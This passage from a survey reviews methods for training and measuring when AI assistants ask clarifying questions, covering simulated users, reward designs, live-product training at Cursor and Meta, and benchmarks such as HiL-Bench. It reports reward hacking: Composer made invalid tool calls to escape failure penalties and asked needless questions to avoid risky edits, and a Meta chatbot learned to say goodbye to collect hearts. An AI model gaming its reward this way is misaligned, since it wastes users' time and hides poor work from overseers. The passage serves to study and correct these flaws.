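| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46.2% | 1 |

The 7B model did nearly as well as GPT-4o, so the method doesn't need an expensive simulator. The 3B model often contradicted the user's real intent, even though that intent was in its prompt. In one case the user wanted the change from the first quarter to the second, but when the assistant asked which period they meant, the 3B model replied "Fiscal Year 2019". The assistant had asked the right question, but the reply didn't make the correct answer any more likely. If the 3B model also played the user in the final test, wrong replies there would have lowered the score too.

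Eight cases are enough to distinguish a user who is nearly always right from one who is nearly always wrong, but not to show how many errors training can tolerate. This tolerance matters because real people also misremember, misunderstand questions and change their minds. An assistant trained on their replies would sometimes lose reward for good questions, and one trained with an accurate simulated user would have no practice with unreliable replies.

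### What the alternatives still need from people

CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training request. Other methods do without one or both, but each still relies on people somewhere.

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward with pairs of better and worse replies. Its method, ACT, starts from 50 to 250 example conversations in which the assistant sometimes asks and sometimes answers. For each assistant turn, a large model writes a losing reply that answers where the example asked, or asks where it answered. During training, the assistant writes its own reply to the same message. If it makes the opposite choice from the example, its reply becomes the new losing reply. If it makes the same choice, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the whole exchange becomes the winning or losing example depending on whether the final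 answer is right. Direct preference optimization then makes the winning version more likely.

With 50 conversations from PACIFIC, ACT scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing correctly between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for imitation. Its F1 after asking was 57.2, compared with 43.5. With 250 conversations, the gaps narrowed to 89.6 against 86.9 for the choice and 62.0 against 56.7 for F1, so ACT is most useful when examples are scarce. Leaving out the simulated continuation barely changed the score for the choice, from 82.2 to 81.4, but lowered the F1 after asking from 57.2 to 50.1. As in CIGAsk, the model learned when to ask mostly from a label and what to ask from the outcome of the conversation.

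Chen and colleagues also replaced the human labels with labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which marked each assistant turn as a question or an answer. Its labels agreed with the human ones 98.5% of the time, and training on them worked almost as well. This automates only the easy part of the human work, which is recognizing whether an existing reply is a question. Deciding whether to ask one is harder, and the example conversations already contained those decisions. ACT has no explicit penalty for asking, so the model learns from the examples when a question is worthwhile.

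Another of their results suggests a risk in creating ambiguous requests artificially. They built a set of database requests by having a model make clear requests ambiguous. After training to imitate 250 conversations, the assistant told the ambiguous requests from the clear ones with 99.8% accuracy, but only about half of its database queries were right. On a reading-comprehension set, the same amount of imitation training gave a score of only 53.5 for choosing between asking and answering. The tasks differ in other ways, but the assistant's near-perfect detection, despite its trouble writing correct queries, suggests that the rewriting left clues about which requests had been altered.

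#### Checklists and judges

Zhao and colleagues trained without example conversations, using incomplete exam questions like those in AskBench. A judge model checked each of the assistant's questions against the list of missing details. A question scores 1 if it covers all of the missing details, 0.8 if it covers some, and −0.8 if it covers none. Answering before the last turn scores −2. On the last turn, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and another question scores −2. People contribute only the original exam questions and answers.

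These rewards make asking safer than answering, because an irrelevant question loses 0.8 while an early answer loses 2, even if it is right. Every request in this training had something missing, so the assistant never practised answering a clear request without asking questions first. The formula also doesn't exclude details the user has already given, so the assistant can earn the reward again by repeating a question.

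The trained assistant's accuracy on the incomplete exam questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and it asked redundant questions in only 3% of conversations. The side effect appeared on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and clear tasks, where the original model had answered every clear task directly and the trained one did so for 62.5%. All the rates reported for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test had only eight of them and that the drop comes from three tasks. The reward would be expected to lower this rate, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

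The checklist, which is supposed to teach the assistant what to ask, is also the least reliable part of the reward. When three judge models scored the same 50 conversations, they agreed 96–98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60–80% of the time on the checklist scores for earlier turns.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) relies on the judge even more. In its booking tasks, a judge model scores each question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the booking succeeds. The assistant earns extra for writing its reasoning and then a question in the required format, and gets only partial credit if the question is missing. A turn with a question can therefore always earn more than a turn without one.

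Task success still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so good questions evidently helped with these tasks. But direct preference optimization on similar synthetic conversations reached 45.7%, so the judge's scores added little beyond what a model could already learn from such data. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, played the user and judged the questions. Training and testing both drew on the same part of an existing dialogue collection. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions and that a model could learn to exploit this in other settings.

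#### Weighting whole conversations

Some methods collect simulated conversations once and then learn from the fixed set. STaR-GATE, for example, kept the best conversation about each request and discarded the rest, which throws away the difference between a mediocre conversation and a terrible one. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, keep them all and imitate each in proportion to its score. The assistant maximises

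$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi(a_t\mid x,\tau_{t-1})\Big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $a_t$ the assistant's message at step $t$, $\tau_{t-1}$ the conversation up to that point, $\pi$ the probability the assistant assigns to the message, and $r$ the score for the whole conversation, here from GPT-4o. A second version subtracts the average score for the same request, so the assistant learns to avoid conversations that went worse than usual.

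The objective is simple to run, but it multiplies every message by the same $r$, so a useful question and a useless one in the same conversation get equal weight. CIGAsk's question score was designed to solve this problem.

Mukherjee and colleagues call a penalty for extra steps "critical" and propose multiplying the score by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for every question. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a question that guarantees a perfect answer is worth asking if the assistant is less than 90% confident without it. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.1 gives the same threshold. The two penalties differ when the answer is likely to be poor even after asking. If a question raises the expected score from 0.30 to 0.35, the discounted score is 0.315, so asking is still worthwhile, whereas the fixed penalty would reduce the score to 0.25. The discount therefore penalizes interruptions least when the assistant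 is least able to help, although few users would mind them less in that case.

Their experiments did not test the discount. Every conversation had three scripted steps, in which the simulated user asked for a solution, encouraged the assistant to think harder, and asked for a final answer. The weighted methods had the highest accuracy in most comparisons, but this is evidence about revising answers to test questions, with no hidden details to ask for and no choice about when to stop.

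### A price the assistant can read

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, made the cost of a question part of the assistant's input. Their reward is

$$R=\text{accuracy}-\alpha\,n-\beta\,w$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of questions and $w$ the number of words in the assistant's final answer. The prompt states $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and training varies them from one conversation to the next. The assistant can ask, answer directly or list the answers to several interpretations at once.

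Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and listing both answers adds eight words. Leaving aside the words that every reply needs, a guess is worth 50, a question $100-\alpha$ and a list $100-8\beta$. With $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=2$, asking is best, at 90 against 84 for the list. If the user is in a hurry and $\alpha$ rises to 30, the list is best. If the user is also listening to the answer while driving, so that $\alpha$ is 60 and $\beta$ is 10, the assistant should guess. Asking is then worth 40 and the list 20, while a guess is still worth 50.

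To train the assistant, Berant and colleagues generate many conversations for each request and pair of costs. They average the reward of each strategy, such as asking and then answering, over all the things the user might have meant, so a lucky guess that suits one user counts for little if it fails the others. The assistant then learns to imitate the best conversations that follow the strategy with the highest average.

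The trained assistant adjusted its behaviour to the stated costs, including values it had not seen in training. Strong models given the same costs in a prompt did not, even when they reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, scored higher on PACIFIC with the same base model (0.774 against 0.726), but the two groups tested on different sets of questions, and CIGAsk didn't have to limit its words or repeated questions.

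This flexibility requires annotators to list each ambiguous request's possible meanings and give a correct answer for each, rather than just label the request as ambiguous. The researchers found some of the listed meanings implausible and used a model to filter the dataset, which left 1,776 training requests from AmbigQA.

### Whether anyone has measured the price

The table shows the human input each method requires and the penalty it gives the model for asking a question. The penalties are on different scales, so they are not directly comparable.

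| Method | What people still supply | Cost of a question in training |
|---|---|---|
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | A list of the items each phrase could mean | 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | 0.3 if the request was clear, however many questions |
| Chen and colleagues | 50–250 example conversations | None stated |
| Zhao and colleagues | Exam questions with answers | 0.8 if the question is off the list |
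| Acikgoz and colleagues | Existing booking dialogues | None |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Existing test questions | A discount, proposed but not used |
| Berant and colleagues | All plausible meanings, with an answer for each | Any value, stated in the prompt |

None of these methods estimates the cost of asking from a real user's data. The researchers either chose the cost themselves or left it implicit in the examples. Berant and colleagues come closest, because their assistant could use a measured cost without retraining, but they leave it to future work to infer that cost from users' preferences or feedback.

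The system that estimates the value of asking at every turn, instead of training for it, has the same gap. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the cost through word budgets. A message within its budget has no cost. Beyond the budget, the cost rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, when the message is twice as long as the budget. Separate budgets for the assistant and the user distinguish the effort of reading a question from the effort of answering it. But the researchers chose the budgets themselves, at 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user in their main comparison. On the household-planning benchmark, they set the cost at 0.0005 per question because the methods they compared against did not account for cost.

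Measuring how much a question burdens people would take fairly little human time compared with answering questions throughout a training run. If people are indifferent between answering a question and receiving a guess that is right 90% of the time, the burden of answering equals a tenth of the value of a correct answer. A few hundred choices of this kind, at different levels of confidence, would give a rough estimate for one task. The burden would probably differ between a driver and someone at a desk, and between a first question and a fourth. People may also misjudge in a survey how much an interruption will bother them, so it is worth looking at what they do when an assistant actually asks.

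## Taking the signal from users of a live product

A company with a working product already has people answering its assistant's questions, because they want the result. Few of them rate replies, but they keep or undo edits, complain, rephrase requests or leave. The company can turn this behaviour into reward without paying participants or introducing the errors of a simulated user. However, every pointless question and bad guess wastes users' time.

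Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trained its coding model Composer in 2026 using signals from users of its live product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

### A new version every five hours

Cursor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. The team then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Speed matters because users' reactions apply to the version they were using, and continuing to train on old reactions can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

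Live feedback is also noisy. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's partner, explains that a model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times so that the results can be compared. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, so a kept edit may mean that the model did well or that the request was easy. Bad attempts also reach real people. Cursor therefore does most of the training in simulation and uses live training to improve a model that people already want to use.

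Cursor tested the result by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Small improvements could add up if the cycle repeats several times a day.

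### How Composer learned to ask too much

Composer also learned to earn reward without helping users. The training program originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples.

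Composer found another loophole in the reward. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", as Jackson and colleagues put it. The share of edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

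Suppose, for example, that an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, and a reply with no edit scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then scores −0.2 on average, so the model does better to ask a question. If the answer doesn't improve the edit's chances, the model does best to ask again, no matter how many questions it has already asked.

The next table compares this reward with one that follows the task to the final edit and subtracts 0.1 for the question.

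| Chance that the user keeps the edit after answering | Edit at once | Ask, with questions scored 0 | Ask, with the final edit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the answer is useless) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 90% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

If questions score 0, asking beats editing at once by the same margin however little the answer helps. If the final edit is scored instead, a useless question scores worse than editing at once and a useful one scores better. A loophole remains when the user gives up after the question, because the model then scores only −0.1. To close it, a request that ends without the edit the user wanted must score no higher than a risky edit.

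A flat bonus for every edit would also stop the decline, but it could make the model ask too few questions. With a bonus of 0.3, the risky edit scores 0.1 and a question scores 0, so the edit is favoured even if the answer would have raised the chance of a good edit to 90%. Cursor has said that the new reward stabilised the editing rate, but not which change it made.

Scoring inaction at zero isn't always a mistake. Cursor had already used live feedback to train Tab, which suggests code as the programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use as an illustration, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion is worthwhile when

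$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)>0$$

which means $p>0.25$. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. Silence costs a programmer little because they can keep typing. A programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets a question still doesn't have the change, and now has to write an answer.

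### Why the usual measures can miss it

Asking too often can raise both the average reward and the share of edits that users keep. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and users keep 90% of the edits, while 40 are risky and users keep 40%. If Composer edits every time, users keep 70 of 100 edits and the average reward is 0.40. If it asks a question on every risky request, users keep 54 of 60 edits, or 90%, and the average reward rises to 0.48. But 40 requests now get a question instead of an edit, which shows up as a fall in the edit rate from 100% to 60%.

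A falling edit rate is only a warning, because some of those requests may have needed a question. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two separate tests that Cursor also uses, one of how the model handles ambiguous requests and one of whether it edits code when it should only answer a question. Real requests often leave much unspecified. The median task description in Cursor's own benchmark, which comes from its engineers' coding sessions, has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

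Even with a good test, someone has to decide how much a model should ask. In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the company tests when a model should ask for clarification and when it should trust the user, and that people's preferences differ.

### The opposite result at Meta

Training on user reactions made a Meta chatbot ask fewer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested a moderate and a strong version against a baseline, with at least a million prompts each.

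Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the strong one. But users had originally put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million prompts. Scores on the helpfulness reward fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

Users often gave hearts to friendly closing messages, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in one version and 2.8% in the other, and the strong version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a message was unclear. Both versions ended about half as many replies with a question. This count includes offers such as "How can I help you further?", so it doesn't measure clarifying questions alone. Still, rewarding closing messages puts questions at a disadvantage because they keep a conversation open.

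Cursor's reward let the model avoid a penalty by asking a question, while Meta's favoured replies that left nothing to ask. Users' reactions therefore have no general bias towards or against questions.

### Learning from the user's next message

A user's next message carries more information than an emoji. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with some feedback or clarification in 26.5% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

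Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the unsatisfactory replies using this feedback and was then trained to prefer each rewrite to the original. Ten people each compared replies from the model before and after this training on 50 turns, and they preferred the trained model's replies 72.6% of the time.

User feedback accounts for only part of the improvement. When a judge model compared replies with ChatGPT's original ones, the untrained model won 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without the old reply or the user's feedback raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites made with both raised it to 52.0%. The feedback was also too noisy to use directly. The gain was 2.5 points without a quality filter and 23.4 points with one.

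Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each piece of the original reply:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is a piece of the reply, $y_{<i}$ the pieces before it, $x$ the conversation, $o$ the user's next message and $\pi$ the model's probability. In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the assistant writes a sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. If the user just changes the subject, the probabilities barely change and the model learns little.

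Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback, modestly raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. The win rate reached 50.7% with randomly chosen conversations, and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly.

Neither study tested clarifying questions, and both methods could teach a model to guess. Suppose the assistant in the earlier financial table example gives the 2018 figure, and the user writes "I meant 2019". A rewrite of the answer gives the 2019 figure, so the model learns to prefer 2019 for a request that never mentioned it. The probability method has the same problem and could also penalise a good question. If the assistant asks which year and the user answers "2019", a model given that answer in advance doesn't need to ask, so the question becomes less probable and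 training discourages it.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) raises the wider problem that a user's message may support a change only under certain conditions, or no lasting change at all. In this example, "2019" should affect only the current conversation, but the model should learn to ask for the year when a request leaves it out.

### What users' behaviour leaves out

A user who doesn't notice a wrong guess gives the same signal as a satisfied one. If a programmer keeps an edit with a hidden bug, the training program may count it as a success. In the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged most of the runs that failed the database check to be successes, though the check was sometimes wrong. Asking too few questions is harder to detect than asking too many, because people notice an unnecessary question but may never discover a wrong assumption.

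Silence is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy the reply, and that some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. Treating silence as a bad rating would penalise useful replies that are less likely to draw one.

Longer tasks delay the signal. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before the user returns. The user will judge a complete result, which is more informative than a reaction to a single edit, but it will be harder to tell whether that result depended on a question at the start or on one of hundreds of later steps. Waiting for these results would also lengthen the five-hour cycle.

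Users who supply the signal may not represent all users. At Meta, hearts clustered in emotional conversations and personal writing. Jin and colleagues found that data from 1,268 users trained a better model than the same amount from ten users. Users who leave because of bad guesses or constant questions stop supplying data.

Privacy settings also affect whose data is in the sample. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data* page, Privacy Mode prevents the company from training on a user's code. It is on by default for teams, and administrators can make it compulsory. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, notes that with the mode off, Cursor may train on prompts, code and editor actions. Live training may therefore use more data from individual programmers than from large companies, whose code and tolerance for interruptions may differ. Using everyone's data would make the sample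 more representative, but it would include code that people and companies wanted to keep private.

Users can also teach a model bad habits on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They call for transparency and consent when collecting the data.

Few companies have enough users for this kind of training. In Meta's test, a million prompts per version were barely enough to distinguish a 9.7% increase in hearts from no change, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 18.7%. A product with 10,000 prompts a day would need 200 days to run the same comparison between two versions. Kept edits are probably much more common than hearts, so a coding product could manage with less traffic. A smaller team can use public logs such as WildChat, but like any fixed archive, they contain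 no user replies to the new model's questions.

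## Measuring whether a model asks at the right times

After training an assistant to ask questions, a team needs to know whether the assistant now asks at better moments or only more often. The rate of asking alone doesn't distinguish the two. If every request in a test is incomplete, a model that always asks gets a perfect score, although it would annoy users whose requests are clear. A useful measurement has to count both the missing information the model obtains and the unnecessary questions it asks.

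### Ask-F1

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the two counts in a score called Ask-F1. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's questions that target something missing. Recall $R$ is the share of the missing facts that the model obtains by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

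$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect recall can't make up for very poor precision.

| Questions asked | Facts found | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A model that asks twenty questions scores half as much as one that asks five, even though it finds all four facts. It also scores less than a model that asks a single good question and then has to guess the other three facts.

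If every successful question finds a different fact, the formula simplifies to $2f/(q+k)$, where $f$ is the number of facts found, $q$ the number of questions and $k$ the number of missing facts. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of finding a fact is more than half the current score. This threshold is 33% for a model scoring 0.67 and 17% for a model scoring 0.33. Ask-F1 therefore discourages questions that are unlikely to find a fact, but the threshold depends on the model's current score, not on how much the user minds being interrupted.

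The definition also counts repeated questions as relevant, so a model can raise its score by repeating itself. If the model that asked twenty questions repeated each of its four relevant ones four more times, its precision would rise to 0.56 and its Ask-F1 to 0.71. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of coding agents, prevents this by counting a question only if it covers something that no earlier question has covered.

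### Requests with nothing missing

Every task in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark has at least three gaps, so a model could do well there partly by assuming that something is always missing. Recall can't test for this habit on complete requests, because it is undefined when there are no gaps to find. *CONTRA* includes 80 complete programming tasks alongside 419 incomplete ones, and counts questions about the complete tasks as wasted. It also reports the share of complete tasks on which an agent asks anything. Only 16% of CONTRA's tasks are complete, whereas 84% of the questions in the financial dataset PACIFIC are clear, so a model could waste many more questions in ordinary use than it does on CONTRA.

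Even a balanced test can give a misleading F1. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed details from half of the tasks in two simulated environments, one for online shopping and one for household chores. He scored only whether the agent asked, and if it asked about an incomplete request, the environment revealed the full one. An agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

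| Household tasks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2, told to ask readily | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1, standard setting | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 76% |

DeepSeek has the higher F1, although it made the right decision less often. Its figures imply that it asked on about three quarters of the complete tasks, compared with about 3% for GPT-5.1.

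A simple alternative is to subtract the asking rate on complete requests from the rate on incomplete ones. A model that always asks and a model that never asks both score zero. GPT-5.1 scores about 46 points and DeepSeek about 25. The Gemma version of CIGAsk asks on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, so it scores about 78. The Qwen version asks on 87% and 26%, so it scores about 61.

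### Facts of unequal importance and questions of unequal cost

Ask-F1 gives every missing fact the same weight. That suits a benchmark in which any single gap makes the result wrong, but in ordinary work the account a payment comes from matters more than the colour of a button. *AM-Bench* (2026) instead estimates the value of asking from task results. It runs each task three times with full information and gives a run that asks the average result of those three, while a run that doesn't ask keeps its own result. If the agent succeeds in two of the three full-information runs, a run that asks scores 0.67, and a run that guesses and fails scores 0.

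This estimate gives the model little credit for asking when it would have succeeded anyway. But it gives full credit for any request for information or approval that the task needs, as if that request had obtained everything missing. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the value of the model's actual questions.

Questions also differ in how much work they take to answer. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, some agents asked which colour or seating section the user wanted without listing the options shown on the screen. The agents otherwise phrased their questions well, and their main weakness was failing to ask at all.

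Timing matters as well, because a late question may mean redoing work, but Ask-F1 would give the same score to a question at the start and one at the end. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on incomplete office tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

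### Testing whether confidence matches the need for help

A calibration test compares a model's stated confidence with its actual success. The evaluator groups tasks by stated confidence and computes

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{success}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$ and $N$ the total. A model that is 90% confident in every task and succeeds on half of them has an error of 0.4. Matsnev measured errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1, depending on the prompt and the test, and its confidence was consistently too high.

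A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help decide when it should ask. For example, a model that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the tasks it will solve and the ones it won't. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but that their confidence hasn't consistently improved at distinguishing between these tasks.

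The same stated uncertainty can also lead to very different behaviour. Matsnev had each model rate from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request was, and told it to ask when the rating reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked on 4% of the incomplete household tasks and DeepSeek on 98%.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested models on the same items with and without the option to ask. The model had to identify which of three colour grids a human speaker had described. The researchers sampled five answers without the option and used the agreement among them as a measure of confidence. When GPT-5-mini could ask, it did so on 6% of the easy items and 17% of the medium and hard ones. Without asking, it had been right only 71% of the time on the items it asked about, compared with 91% overall, so it was asking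 where it needed help. Its five answers had still agreed 96% of the time on those items, so whether it asked was a better sign that it needed help than its measured confidence was.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about roughly a quarter of the items at every level of difficulty. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. One of the researchers answered all 116 questions, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

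A fuller test of calibrated clarification would combine these methods:

1. Prepare a complete and an incomplete version of each task, and have the model state its chance of succeeding without asking.
2. Run each incomplete version several times with no option to ask, and several times with the missing details supplied. The difference in success is the value of help.
3. Compare the stated chance with the actual success rate without help.
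4. Give the model the option to ask, and check whether it does so when the value of help exceeds the cost of a question, and stays silent on the complete versions.

The evaluator should collect the stated chance in a separate run, because Matsnev found that average success fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, as he used prompts that required more reporting of uncertainty. Where a program can check the results, users only need to judge how much a question burdens them.

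### HiL-Bench

Scale AI's HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, applies Ask-F1 to 300 tasks, half software engineering and half writing database queries. Expert annotators took tasks that leading models could already solve and added three to five gaps to each, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing, as when a question about "quick pit stops" doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictory, such as a request about northern California that names schools in the south.

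Each gap had to be realistic, fit the task and make the result wrong if the agent ignored it. Each also needed a single correct resolution that the agent could not guess, find in the files or infer from how another gap was resolved. Independent auditors checked every task in five or six rounds. Automated tests then confirmed that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model came close to 90% with the gaps filled.

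Many gaps appear only once the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had just the task description.

A frozen model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers the agent's questions in place of a person. It compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the annotators' stored resolution if the question targets a gap, or the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. If its errors are independent, an agent that asks four valid questions once each gets all four answers only 69% of the time, though it can rephrase a rejected question. Llama also matches each question to at most one gap, so an agent that combines two questions to save the user time gets only one answer.

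Success rates in the table are the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts. The other three columns cover both kinds of task.

| Model | Success with full information (database / software) | Success when it must decide to ask (database / software) | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 56% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
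| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 40% | 49% | 44% |

Across both kinds of task, success fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the agent had to decide whether to ask. The fall is steep partly because overlooking one gap in the information is enough to fail a task. If Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. Its actual success rate on database tasks was 39%, so a rate this low is compatible with an agent that asks about most of what it needs.

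#### How the models failed

A judge model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error. The GPT models asked between one and two questions per task and mostly acted on wrong assumptions, which accounted for 76–89% of their reasoning errors on database tasks, whether or not they could ask questions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad, and only 36% addressed a gap in the task. Claude explored at length and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but still submitted an answer.

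The evidence for this last pattern is thin. *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's summary of the results (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude recognised it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", which are runs where the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That percentage comes from only 20 failed database runs, in which Claude had no tool for asking. With the tool, Claude's share was 40%, compared with 29–35% for the other three models, with 20 to 35 runs per model. The finding about the GPT models' wrong beliefs is based on nearly 100 runs per model and condition.

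#### Training on the benchmark

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier successful question. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. This shaped reward gives feedback on every question, which Ask-F1 alone would not.

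Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that task success also rose. Both precision and recall improved, so the model was not just asking more questions of the same quality.

The reward favors asking more than Ask-F1 does. With four gaps, a successful question adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55. Since a miss subtracts only 0.1, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. The model that asks twenty questions to find all four facts would score 0.6, and the one that asks a single good question would score 0.55, which reverses their order under Ask-F1.

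Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than within a domain. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. But both domains used the same tool and the same judge, and every task had several gaps, so the model may have learned in part that there is always something to ask. Testing it on versions of the tasks with nothing missing would show how much of the transfer comes from this.

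#### Newer models

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page has a ranking of newer models, which gave the following scores on 5 December 2026.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 ± 4.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 ± 4.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.0 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 ± 5.3 |
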